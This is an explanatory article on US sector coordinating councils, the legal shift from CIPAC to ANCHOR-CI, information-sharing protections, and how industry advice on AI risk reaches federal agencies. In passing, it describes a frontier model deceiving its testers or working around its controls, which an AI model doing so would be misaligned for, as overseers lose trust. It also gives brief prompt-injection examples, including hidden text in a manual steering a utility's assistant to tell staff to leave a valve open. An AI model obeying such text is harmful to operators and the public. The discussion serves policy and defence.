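# Sector coordinating councils and other public-private partnerships as channels for AI safety advice to government

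## What sector coordinating councils are

A sector coordinating council (SCC) is a group of companies and trade associations that represents one sector of American critical infrastructure, such as banking, electricity or health care, to the federal government. Members tell federal agencies what threatens their systems and what help they want, and agencies use the council to reach the whole industry at once. Companies join voluntarily, and the council has no regulatory power. Since 2023, the councils' advice has also covered the risks of artificial intelligence.

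### Critical infrastructure and its owners

Congress wrote the usual definition of critical infrastructure into law in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition is broad. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service background report for members of Congress, describes a national database for which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the states to nominate assets. The database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks.

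For most purposes the government works by sector instead. Presidential directives divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, water, communications and health care. Less obvious sectors include dams and "commercial facilities", such as shops, hotels and entertainment venues.

Much of this is privately owned, and the councils exist to ease the problem that creates. A company protects its plant against losses it would bear itself, but it has less reason to pay for protection against losses that would fall on everyone else, which can be far larger. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and carmakers stopped production. The utility's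 own investigation found that its equipment was in good order and that high winds had made a routine venting of gas dangerous. The company had not foreseen this danger, although no one else was well placed to discover it.

A government in that position can order owners to spend more on safety, and in some sectors it does. American policy has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation instead. In return for taking part, companies get threat information that only the government holds, analysis of national risks that few of them could afford, and a chance to talk to officials who are not there to inspect them. Similar voluntary arrangements are common abroad. Australia, for example, groups its operators by sector in a Trusted Information Sharing Network.

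### From the 1998 directive to the 2024 memorandum

President Clinton set the pattern in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63. It required federal agencies to work with companies to remove serious weaknesses in the country's infrastructure within five years, and to avoid new regulation where they could. This effort produced the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), member organisations that circulate threat warnings within an industry. They developed slowly, and in December 2000 a commission chartered by Congress found them "still embryonic".

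The councils date from the first National Infrastructure Protection Plan, which DHS issued in 2006. The plan gave each sector two councils, one for industry and one for government. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of senior executives that advises the president, described the arrangement that February, when the plan was still in interim form. It said the industry council would be the government's "principal point of entry" into its sector and would organise, run and govern itself (NIAC, 2006).

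DHS also created a legal framework in 2006, known as CIPAC, that let the councils advise officials in private. It ended that framework in March 2025 and replaced it with another, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. The councils are private bodies and continued to exist in the meantime. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates the partnership, gave an assurance that their work would continue, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. According to a July 2026 commentary in CyberScoop, the councils did lose the means to give agencies advice agreed as a group without triggering the law on advisory committees.

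Two presidents rewrote the general critical infrastructure policy but kept the council structure. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21, of February 2013, shifted the emphasis from protecting particular sites against terrorists to keeping services running through all kinds of hazards. In April 2024 President Biden replaced it with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), usually called NSM-22, which kept the 16 sectors and their councils. CISA's public guide to the change, also titled *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, lists advances in AI among the reasons the 2013 directive needed replacing.

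NSM-22 is the directive in force today, but it has little practical effect. An executive order of March 2025 put it under review. DHS has since told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it has paused the memorandum's implementation and that sector risk assessments cannot proceed until the review ends. This was still the case in July 2026. A separate 2026 GAO report still cites the memorandum, alongside federal law, as the source of another office's authority over cybersecurity rules. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, does not mention NSM-22, but it calls for fewer "redundant advisory bodies" across the infrastructure sectors, without naming any.

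The arrangement has a firmer basis in statute than in presidential policy, because a pause in that policy does not repeal an act of Congress. In January 2021 Congress set out the duties of the federal agencies that deal with each sector, in the part of the U.S. Code headed *Sector Risk Management Agencies* (2021).

### Who sits on a council, and who sits opposite

CISA's *Sector Coordinating Councils* describes the councils as "self-organized and self-governed" and lists their members as owners and operators, their trade associations and other industry representatives. Membership can be broad. The health care sector, for example, includes hospitals, makers of drugs and medical supplies, researchers and firms that manage supply chains. The same ransomware can stop work at a rural hospital and a multinational drug company, even though they have little in common as businesses.

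A council gives companies and government agencies an established way to contact each other in an emergency. Between emergencies, its members help write the sector's security plan, take part in exercises, share good cybersecurity practices and tell the government what research they need.

Until 2025, each council chose its own members. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a non-profit for cross-sector coordination, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that some councils consisted mostly of senior people from operating companies, while others admitted trade associations. Under the new framework, the councils are less self-governed than they were in their first two decades. CISA must approve each council, its member organisations and its leaders, and the agency's director can appoint further participants. A former insider quoted by CyberScoop pointed out that the published notice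 left open how the director would choose them.

Each SCC has a counterpart government coordinating council (GCC), made up of the federal, state, local, tribal and territorial agencies with responsibilities in that sector. The GCC exists partly so that the agencies can agree among themselves before they meet the companies. It is led by a federal agency called the sector risk management agency (SRMA). The SRMA is the Department of Health and Human Services for health care, the Treasury for finance, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. DHS leads or shares the lead in 10 of the 16 sectors. Older documents and some current web pages use the term "sector-specific agency", which the U.S. Code now treats as equivalent.

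The SRMA is the government's regular point of contact for its sector. It assesses the sector's risks, helps share information and supports companies when something goes wrong. SRMAs also had to send DHS an initial assessment of AI risk for every sector, according to GAO.

Suppose several hospitals notice the same fault in a piece of diagnostic software. Any of them can complain to the supplier or write to the Department of Health and Human Services. If they take the matter to the council, insurers and device makers can say whether they have seen it too, and the members can agree on what to ask for. The council then raises it in a joint meeting with the GCC, where the department hears one shared position from the sector. If the fault could affect banks or utilities, the chairs and vice chairs of all the SCCs can discuss it in their own cross-sector council.

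How well this works in practice varies a good deal. Nobody has comprehensive figures on how many companies take part. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study that found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities actively engaged through the partnership. Those that did tended to have powerful trade or professional associations and a fairly specific threat that each member could see might affect it. On the government side, officials at SRMAs complained in a 2023 GAO review of having "limited or no dedicated resources" for the job. A council's advice may therefore reflect the views of only part of its sector.

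### How a council differs from similar bodies

Several other organisations bring industry and government together, often with the same companies in them, and it is easy to mix them up.

An ISAC produces threat information for its members, while a coordinating council produces advice for officials. If malicious software turns up in one hospital's network in the morning, the health sector's ISAC can alert the others by lunchtime. The council is where the industry later works out what it wants the government to do about such software. ISACs run operations centers and put out bulletins, such as WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), which told water utilities about the new framework. Many councils support an ISAC in their sector, but one can exist without the other. The food industry's ISAC closed in 2008 because too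 few companies used it and returned under that name only in 2023, but the sector still had its coordinating council in the meantime.

Trade associations and sector coordinating councils differ in whose interests they have to reconcile. The American Hospital Association (2026), which also sent its members news of ANCHOR-CI, represents hospitals and can lobby for them against insurers or drug companies. The health council has to find a position that hospitals, insurers and drug companies can all accept, and it has a government council as its counterpart. The distinction isn't strict, since associations hold seats on many councils and bring their members' views with them.

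The government creates federal advisory committees and chooses their members. The secretary of homeland security, for example, appoints the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council. The simplest way to distinguish an SCC from an advisory committee is therefore to look at who chooses its members. By that test, the SCCs have become more like advisory committees than the bodies the 2006 plan described, because their membership and leaders now need CISA's approval.

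Standards bodies write specifications that a product or an organisation can meet or fail. Examples are the International Organization for Standardization and, in health care, Health Level Seven, which publishes the formats computers use to exchange medical records. A council can recommend a practice and may press its members hard to adopt it, but members can't earn a certificate for doing so.

Unlike a coordinating council, a regulator can issue binding rules and punish companies that break them. The Transportation Security Administration had the authority to regulate pipeline operators for years but chose to work with them on voluntary standards. It issued binding directives in 2021, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Some agencies both regulate companies and work with them voluntarily. The Department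 of Health and Human Services, for example, leads the health partnership and also enforces rules on the privacy and security of patient records. These agencies usually keep the two jobs apart, but what companies say in the voluntary setting can still influence rules. To help decide which companies its draft regulation on reporting cyberattacks should cover, CISA used plans that the sectors' public and private councils had written years earlier.

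### Four kinds of AI safety input

"AI safety" means different things to a hospital administrator and to an engineer at a company that trains large models. Advice or information to government about harm from AI can concern any of four things, and infrastructure operators are better placed to speak about some of them than others.

AI used in infrastructure can cause harm without an attacker, even when the model is quite simple. For example, a hospital might install software that flags patients at risk of sepsis. The software does well in trials, but after the hospital changes its record system, it starts to miss cases, and nobody notices for some weeks. Operators know this kind of harm at first hand, often better than the supplier does, because the failure depends on local equipment, habits and patients.

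**Attacks made with AI** include a criminal cloning a finance director's voice to phone the accounts department, or using a model to find a flaw in a utility's software. Operators know what such an attack looks like and what damage it does to them, but they often cannot tell whether AI was involved, since malicious code carries no reliable mark of who or what wrote it. The company whose model the attacker used may have better evidence in its usage records.

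**Attacks on AI systems** include corrupting the data from which a bank's fraud detector learns, or hiding instructions in a document so that a hospital's AI assistant will follow them. Operators can report on the systems they run, but they know much less about attacks further up the supply chain, such as tampering with a model before they bought it or stealing the model from its developer.

Some hazards come from what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can do or tend to do, whoever is using them. For example, a model might deceive the people testing it or work around the controls on its behaviour. The evidence is mostly in the developer's training records, internal tests and unreleased models, and a water utility has none of it.

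The boundary between the first kind and the last is getting harder to draw. A hospital that lets a frontier model act on its own in the hospital's systems could well be the first to see it misbehave, but the developer would be the one able to look for the cause. On most questions about frontier models, then, an infrastructure council can pass on its members' worries but has little evidence of its own. The existing sector closest to the developers is information technology, which covers software makers. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal to give AI its own sector.

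## The law that lets councils advise in private

Federal officials can ask a single company for its opinion with little formality, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) may apply when several companies give an agency advice they have agreed on. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if they include people from outside the government. Congress passed it because such groups had multiplied and the public could not easily find out who sat on them or what they asked for.

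### What FACA demands

Before an agency can use an advisory committee, it must announce the committee publicly, find that it serves the public interest and give it a clearly defined purpose. The members must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* covers the membership balance plan that agencies must draw up for this. The committee meets in public, normally after at least 15 days' notice, and a federal official approves the agenda and attends. The agency keeps detailed minutes and opens the committee's papers to the public. The committee ends after two years unless the agency renews it.

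Some security advice does reach the government this way. The Federal Communications Commission has a FACA council on the security and reliability of communications networks. On June 8, the FCC (2026) gave notice that the council's new term would open with a meeting on June 23, 15 days later.

That suits general advice about good practice, but it works much less well when a utility wants to explain which of its control systems an intruder could reach. Attackers could learn where to look from a published agenda, and competitors, journalists and the lawyers of any customer who later sued could read the minutes. Fifteen days is also a long wait if someone is already exploiting a weakness.

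FACA lets an agency close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as classified information or trade secrets. For a December 2025 meeting of one of its advisory councils, DHS offered a public livestream of the first hour and closed the remaining two and a half hours, which were to include "sensitive DHS Operations" (DHS, 2025). So the act doesn't force companies to describe their weaknesses in public. But the agency must justify each closure in advance, and outsiders learn when the group met and roughly why. A company can't know beforehand how much of the conversation will stay private, and many company lawyers would advise silence for that reason alone.

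FACA has limits, which became important when the councils lost their exemption. The regulation that applies it, published in the eCFR, excludes meetings where officials want each person's own view, or only facts. In 1989 the Supreme Court also held that FACA did not cover the American Bar Association's committee on judicial nominees. The Justice Department regularly asked for the committee's opinion, but the government had neither created nor controlled it. A trade association can therefore send a department a position that all its members share. FACA becomes a problem when officials convene a group and sit with it while it works out a recommendation, which is what a sector coordinating council and its government counterpart do in a joint meeting.

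### Section 871

The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created DHS, lets the secretary set up advisory committees, appoint their members and exempt the committees from FACA (section 871). The secretary must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving the committee's purpose and membership. A committee lasts two years, but the secretary can extend it any number of times, by up to two years each time.

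Most departments have no such general power. The Treasury, for example, could not on its own have exempted the banks' council. The councils of all 16 sectors therefore came to depend on one cabinet secretary's decision.

The secretary does not have to use the exemption. The Homeland Security Advisory Council has existed under the same section since 2003 but operates under FACA, according to a DHS notice about its charter (2022). The secretary did exempt the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up to review major cyberattacks, because its members might need classified, law enforcement and confidential business information, according to DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). DHS also committed to publishing the board's advice "whenever possible", with redactions. An exempt body can therefore be fairly open about its conclusions if the department wants it to be.

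### CIPAC, 2006 to 2025

DHS used section 871 in 2006 to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Despite its name, CIPAC was mainly a legal framework under which each sector's industry and government councils met, exempt from FACA. Successive secretaries kept the exemption, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024).

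A former CISA official described the practical effects in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. Councils could meet officials privately, without public notice, and could arrange meetings quickly when they needed to. They could choose members for their expertise instead of balancing points of view, and they were exempt from FACA's public record-keeping rules.

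CISA's *2022 CIPAC Charter* (2022) required everyone who took part in CIPAC's activities to follow its rules. Cross-sector councils that produced "consensus advice" also had to follow compliance procedures issued by a designated federal officer, much as a FACA committee works under a federal official. Working groups could draw members from several sectors and bring in outside specialists as needed.

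The secretary renewed CIPAC's charter for two years on September 9, 2024, but DHS ended CIPAC six months later with a notice dated March 12, 2025. An archive label on CISA's *CIPAC Frequently Asked Questions* links the page's retirement to that notice and to Executive Order 14217, which President Trump had signed on February 19. In the order, he called for a smaller federal bureaucracy and told three of his senior White House advisers to identify more advisory committees to abolish. His argument was for fewer advisory bodies of any kind and did not criticize CIPAC's work. CyberScoop counted CIPAC among many DHS advisory bodies that Secretary Kristi Noem closed that year.

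### The notice of July 1, 2026

More than 15 months later, DHS established the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), in a seven-page Federal Register notice. It again relied on section 871 and again exempted the framework from FACA. The purpose clause, which CyberScoop quoted, covers reviewing threats, discussing possible vulnerabilities and "forming recommendations". Forming recommendations matters most legally, because exchanging facts would not have needed an exemption.

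The notice creates four types of council, which Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, sets out:

- Critical infrastructure sector councils keep the old pairing of a sector coordinating council with its government counterpart.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors.
- Critical infrastructure industry councils are for industries that fit none of the existing sectors, or that spread over several.
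- Regional coordinating councils deal with risks particular to one part of the country.

The former official in CyberScoop thinks the cross-sector councils matter most, since a flaw in one cloud service can harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at once. The official suggests AI threats as one topic such a council could cover. These councils are less new than the article implies, because the 2022 charter already provided for them. It is harder to tell what form the regional councils would take. CISA might create one for each of its ten regional offices, or build them around hazards such as a major earthquake in the Pacific Northwest.

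The councils' membership has changed more than their structure. CISA's director can now remove members as well as approve and add them. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, says the sector agencies recommend members and the director decides. Besides operators and officials, the councils are open to organisations with "direct responsibility for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure security and resilience activities" (the filing, quoted in Smart Cities Dive). Because FACA does not apply, the act does not require DHS to balance these members with, say, patients' groups or independent AI researchers.

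Most seats go to organisations, so the people in them speak for an employer or an industry. This affects which ethics law applies. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains that, in general, a person who joins an advisory committee to represent a particular interest is not a government employee, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law for federal employees does not apply. An expert appointed for his or her own knowledge is likely to count as a "special government employee", and that law does apply unless the appointing official grants an exemption. A bank's delegate who sits as a representative may therefore argue for the bank's interests.

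HSToday pointed out that CIPAC's charter contained rules on ethics, meetings and records that the ANCHOR-CI notice lacks. CISA may supply such rules elsewhere. ANCHOR-CI has its own charter, dating from June 2026, and is run by an executive secretariat inside CISA, according to Paubox's *CISA launches ANCHOR-CI advisory body to strengthen federal cybersecurity*.

The two frameworks also differ in who receives the advice. CIPAC's cross-sector councils could address "relevant federal agencies". ANCHOR-CI's councils advise the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director, according to the summary in the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). A recommendation from the banks' council would therefore formally go to DHS, although the Treasury leads that sector. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory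 Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reported that ANCHOR-CI will run for two years, until mid-2028, unless the secretary extends it.

### Whether CIPAC ever protected companies from liability

Accounts disagree about what legal protections, if any, companies lost under the new framework. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC "extended liability protections to participants", which let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, but ANCHOR-CI omits those protections. HIPAA Journal made the same claim in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. WaterISAC passed a similar concern on to water utilities. But FDD says ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections, and the former official in CyberScoop describes only an exemption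 from FACA.

The statute supports the former official. Section 871 allows the secretary to set aside one law, FACA. It contains nothing that would shield a company from antitrust law, lawsuits or regulators. DHS could not have created such a shield in CIPAC's charter, because a department cannot suspend an act of Congress without authority from Congress. CISA's 2024 renewal notice also names FACA as the law from which secretaries had exempted CIPAC. CIPAC therefore provided no liability shield, and ANCHOR-CI does not change companies' position on this point.

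The exemption frees the councils from open meetings and public minutes, but anyone can still request their papers under the Freedom of Information Act once those papers are in a federal agency's files. The former official calls it "a common misconception" that the exemption shields them from the act. The agency must release a requested document unless one of the usual exceptions applies, such as the one for confidential business information. The act covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to papers that stay with the council's own members.

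Antitrust law also still applies, though the risk is smaller than it sounds. Since a 1961 case about a railroad campaign against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly petition the government without breaking antitrust law. That rule would normally protect a joint recommendation to DHS, but not a private agreement to stop buying from a particular AI supplier, even if the companies reached it at a council meeting.

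The exemption also does not stop a customer from suing a company over a weakness it admitted to, or a supplier from suing over a claim that its product is unsafe. Section 871 does not require a regulator who hears about a violation in a council meeting to disregard it. Agencies may promise to keep their regulators out of these meetings, but the section does not require them to.

### Where the legal protection comes from

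Two other laws do protect companies against some of these risks. Companies may have credited CIPAC with this protection because the same people used all three.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme, based on a 2002 law, lets a company voluntarily send DHS information about the security of its systems and ask for protection. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* defines the material broadly, as information "not customarily in the public domain" about actual, potential or threatened interference with critical infrastructure, among other things. The programme's regulations, which DHS amended in a Federal Register rule of December 21, 2022, exempt this material from freedom-of-information requests and restrict what regulators may do with it. Regulators can still demand the same facts from the company under their own powers.

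The other is the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects companies that exchange technical details of cyber threats, and defenses against them, with each other or with the government. The details can include software flaws and methods of exploiting them. The company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. To be safe from lawsuits when it shares with the federal government, it must normally send the details through DHS's reporting system, so mentioning them at a council meeting would not be enough.

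| Risk to the company | FACA exemption (CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI) | Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | 2015 information-sharing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open meetings and public minutes | Removed | FACA does not apply to the submission | No provision |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Antitrust claims | Remains | Remains | Removed for sharing threat details, but not for price-fixing or boycotts |
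| Civil lawsuits | Remains | No direct use of the submission in a civil case | No lawsuit over the sharing itself |
| Use by regulators | Remains | Barred unless the company consents | Barred for enforcement, but the details may inform cybersecurity rules |

The 2015 law leaves a large gap for AI safety. Its wording covers a trick that makes an AI system ignore its security controls, but not a medical model that gradually becomes less accurate, because nobody has attacked anything. It also doesn't cover policy advice, so it doesn't help a council that wants to recommend testing standards for AI.

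The law is also close to expiring. Its current extension ends on December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Congress originally enacted the law for ten years, let it lapse at the end of September 2025, and revived it in mid-November as part of the deal that ended a government shutdown. Since then, Congress has passed only short extensions. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes of "a handful".

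Few people involved seem to want the law to disappear. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Experts interviewed for a recent GAO report on AI and cybersecurity also favoured a long renewal, Bureaucracy Times noted, and the Trump administration has repeatedly called for one. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A stopgap bill introduced in the House on December 8 would extend the law again. Matishak expects Paul to give up the chair next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

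Officials are trying to get more reports from the same companies. On November 12, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If the law lapsed, encouraging reports would be harder, because companies' lawyers would have to consider each one without the law's protection. A lapse would not affect ANCHOR-CI or the 2002 programme, and details companies had already shared would stay protected.

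### One flaw, three dates

Suppose many water utilities use the same AI assistant to read equipment manuals and draft maintenance orders. An engineer discovers that hidden text in a manual can make the assistant tell staff to leave a valve open. The members of the water sector's coordinating council want to jointly recommend that DHS warn every user and press the supplier for a fix.

In 2024 the council could take this to a private, unannounced meeting with CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency and draft the recommendation there with the officials. The utility that found the flaw could send the technical details through DHS's reporting system under the protection of the 2015 law, and submit its own test results under the 2002 programme. If a journalist requested the recommendation, CISA would have to release it or find an exception that applied. If the utilities agreed among themselves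 to boycott the supplier, CIPAC would give them no defence to an antitrust claim.

By late 2025 CIPAC no longer existed. The utilities could still meet on their own, and each could tell CISA what it knew and what it wanted done. They could probably also have sent a joint letter if they wrote it without the government's involvement. The former official in CyberScoop is stricter, saying that the councils could no longer give group advice without triggering FACA. A cautious lawyer might have agreed, since DHS had spent 19 years building these councils into its own plans. CISA could not safely call the council in to work out a recommendation together without first setting up a FACA committee, with a charter, balanced membership and public notice. The 2015 law that could protect the technical details was out of force in October and back in force in December, but the 2002 programme was available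 throughout.

The private joint meeting has been lawful again since July 2026, provided CISA has approved the council and its members. The recommendation would go to the secretary through CISA's director. If hospitals and factories use the same assistant, CISA could refer the flaw to a cross-sector council instead. The director could also bring in participants the utilities had not chosen, perhaps including the assistant's supplier. While the 2015 law remains in force, the utilities have the same exposure to lawsuits and antitrust claims as in 2024. If it lapses on December 11, they can still agree on the recommendation in private, but the engineer's employer would not have that law's protection from lawsuits when it sends in the technical details.

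## How council advice enters federal work on AI risk

Advice from a sector coordinating council has no legal force. A federal agency can adopt, rewrite or ignore it, and need not explain its decision to the council. The U.S. Code requires each sector risk management agency (SRMA) to collaborate with the companies in its sector, but not to accept their recommendations. NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum, calls public-private collaboration "vital to this effort" (text reproduced by the American Presidency Project), but it does not oblige officials to follow industry's advice either.

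A company's concern has to get past many people before it reaches a federal document. No law sets out the steps, and councils have written their own procedures, so the order varies. Usually a member raises the concern, a working group drafts a text and the council agrees on it. The council then discusses the text with its government counterpart in a joint meeting, and the Sector Risk Management Agency (SRMA) decides what to do with it.

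### From the control room to the council

Suppose a regional electricity company uses an AI tool to help run its part of the grid, and the tool sends routine commands straight to the equipment. After technicians replace some sensors, the tool misinterprets the new readings and twice issues switching commands that would overload a transformer. An operator notices and cancels them both times. Nobody has attacked the system, and no customer loses power.

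The concern could easily end there. The engineers may treat it as a sensor problem, fix it and move on. The company's lawyers may point out that the supply contract restricts what the company can tell others about the tool, or worry about how a regulator would interpret the incident. A blackout would be hard to hide, but outsiders rarely hear about a command that somebody cancelled in time.

A company with a seat on the council can raise a problem through its delegate. A utility without a seat has to persuade its trade association that the problem matters to other members too. The council's leaders then decide whether to put the problem on the agenda, and if they do, a working group drafts something.

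The group's engineers might want a person to confirm any AI command that would push equipment outside its normal limits, and want suppliers to warn every customer when a dangerous fault is found. The group's advice then depends largely on who has time to attend. If its members include a supplier, or a utility about to sign a large contract with one, the group may replace the duty to warn customers with a sentence encouraging everyone to share information.

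The full council can weaken the text further. Small cooperatives may have one person in the control room at night and object to a rule that adds to that person's work. Larger companies may have bought the tool so that nobody would have to confirm its commands. Both could accept "appropriate human oversight", which requires very little of either. Where a council works by consensus, any determined member can weaken a recommendation through this kind of bargaining. But some of the editing is useful. Removing the utility's name and the make of its sensors protects the company and makes the advice relevant to utilities with different equipment.

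### From the joint meeting to a federal document

At the joint meeting, officials can improve the text or weaken it. The Department of Energy, which leads the federal side for electricity, may know of a similar fault at another utility. Another agency may object that the recommendation encroaches on its authority. Since July 2026, formal recommendations have gone to the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director, and either can leave them unanswered. The Energy Department, having heard the discussion at the meeting, can still act on its own.

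Before the department can act on a council's recommendation, somebody there has to take it up. Officials at sector risk management agencies told GAO in 2023 that they had few people and little money for this work, so a recommendation can fail because nobody has time for it. An official may also decide that existing guidance covers the problem, or prefer to wait until there has been more than one incident.

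The concern could then appear in a sector risk assessment, which describes what might go wrong and how serious it would be, in a sector plan, which sets priorities for the agency and the industry, or in guidance, which recommends precautions to companies. None of these documents can force a utility to keep a person in charge of its transformers. Binding requirements for the main power grid come from reliability standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation develops and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves through a separate procedure.

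Documents also lose detail as they move up through the government. Under NSM-22, the secretary of homeland security was to send the president a national risk management plan every two years, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024). A fault that fills a page in a working group's draft might get a paragraph in the energy assessment and half a sentence in the national plan, which covers all 16 sectors.

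### The sector AI risk assessments

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, used this route. It gave sector risk management agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and consider ways to reduce them, and it required a new assessment every year. Nine agencies sent DHS 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2024, is the fullest public account of these assessments.

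CISA held a workshop for the agencies on November 6 and gave them a template. It issued guidance on types of AI risk in December. The assessments were due on January 29, so an agency that waited for the guidance had at most about eight weeks, including the holidays, to consult its industry and write its assessment.

Nearly all the agencies told GAO that they had asked their coordinating councils for input, and 17 of the 18 councils GAO asked confirmed it. (There are more councils than sectors because some sectors have more than one.) These matching answers are good evidence that the agencies asked, but they don't show how much the councils sent back, or whether their replies had been through a working group and a vote. Eight weeks is very little time for that, and some councils may have only forwarded comments from a few members.

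CISA's December guidance divided AI risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The first category includes physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. The third covers flaws in planning, building or running a system that make it malfunction or behave in unintended ways. DHS used the same categories again in its April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure companies.

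The utility's transformer problem belongs under design and implementation failures. There is no separate category for hazards that come from frontier models themselves. An agency could have classed those hazards as design failures, but the order gave it little reason to. The order required agencies to assess "potential risks related to the use of AI in critical infrastructure sectors", as quoted in a report on AI in infrastructure by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Operators know a lot about those risks, so the assignment suited the councils.

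DHS released the April guidelines together with separate guidance on AI and weapons of mass destruction, MeriTalk reported. The guidelines, titled *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risk: Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, were voluntary. The order had required DHS to incorporate the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI risk management framework, which is also voluntary. DHS also drew on CISA's comparison of all the sector assessments, so officials edited anything a council had contributed at least twice.

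According to that comparison, the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They reported that their sectors mostly used it for work that was already partly automated and expected to give it more complex jobs later. The agencies consistently thought attackers would use AI to extend their existing methods. To reduce the risks, the agencies suggested familiar measures, such as staff training and incident planning, and some specific to AI, including checks on data and models and "human monitoring of automated processes".

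The utility's request could well have ended up as a phrase like that one. An engineer couldn't learn from it which commands a person should confirm, and readers couldn't tell whether the idea came from a power company, a bank or CISA's own staff.

### What GAO found

GAO checked the assessments against six activities that it had drawn from federal guidance on managing risk. None of the 17 covered all six.

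| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Explain how the agency made the assessment | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

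The agencies' assessments all listed uses of AI, and almost all listed precautions, but only one gave the likelihood of the risks it described. Without likelihoods, an agency has no sound way to decide whether a faulty grid tool deserves attention before, say, a forged voice message to a power plant. Some of the lists also lacked detail. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name any.

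The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on a fast-changing technology. DHS was also partly responsible. In its 2023 template and guidance, which most agencies followed, it did not ask them to state a risk's likelihood or overall level, or to match precautions to risks. If a council had collected figures on near misses, officials would have had no place on the form to record them.

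GAO measured whether each assessment was complete, but a complete assessment can still be wrong. An agency that invented a probability would have scored better than one that admitted it didn't know. Still, the criticism that the assessments were incomplete seems fair to me, because agencies could have roughly ranked risks as low, medium or high even with poor data, and that would have helped DHS decide what to work on.

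DHS had started revising the template before the audit came out. Its August 2024 version asked agencies to match precautions to particular uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that neither this version nor a framework DHS issued that November fully addressed likelihood. DHS's AI Safety and Security Board, which included the heads of AI companies, had helped with the framework. GAO recommended that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps and share the result with every SRMA. DHS agreed and promised further guidance by March 31, 2025.

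### Consulted, cited or followed

An agency consults a council when it asks for the council's views, and cites it when a document names the council as a source. The council changes a decision only if the agency does something it would not otherwise have done. People who defend or attack the councils often confuse these three things, and there is much more public evidence for some than for others.

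Consultation on the 2024 assessments is well documented because agencies and councils confirmed it separately, but there is less evidence of citation. Fifteen assessments fully explained their methods, and GAO mentions coordination with stakeholders among the methods agencies described. This shows that agencies recorded consulting people outside government, but it doesn't show which sentences came from whom. GAO also omitted the sector each finding concerned because the assessments might contain sensitive information.

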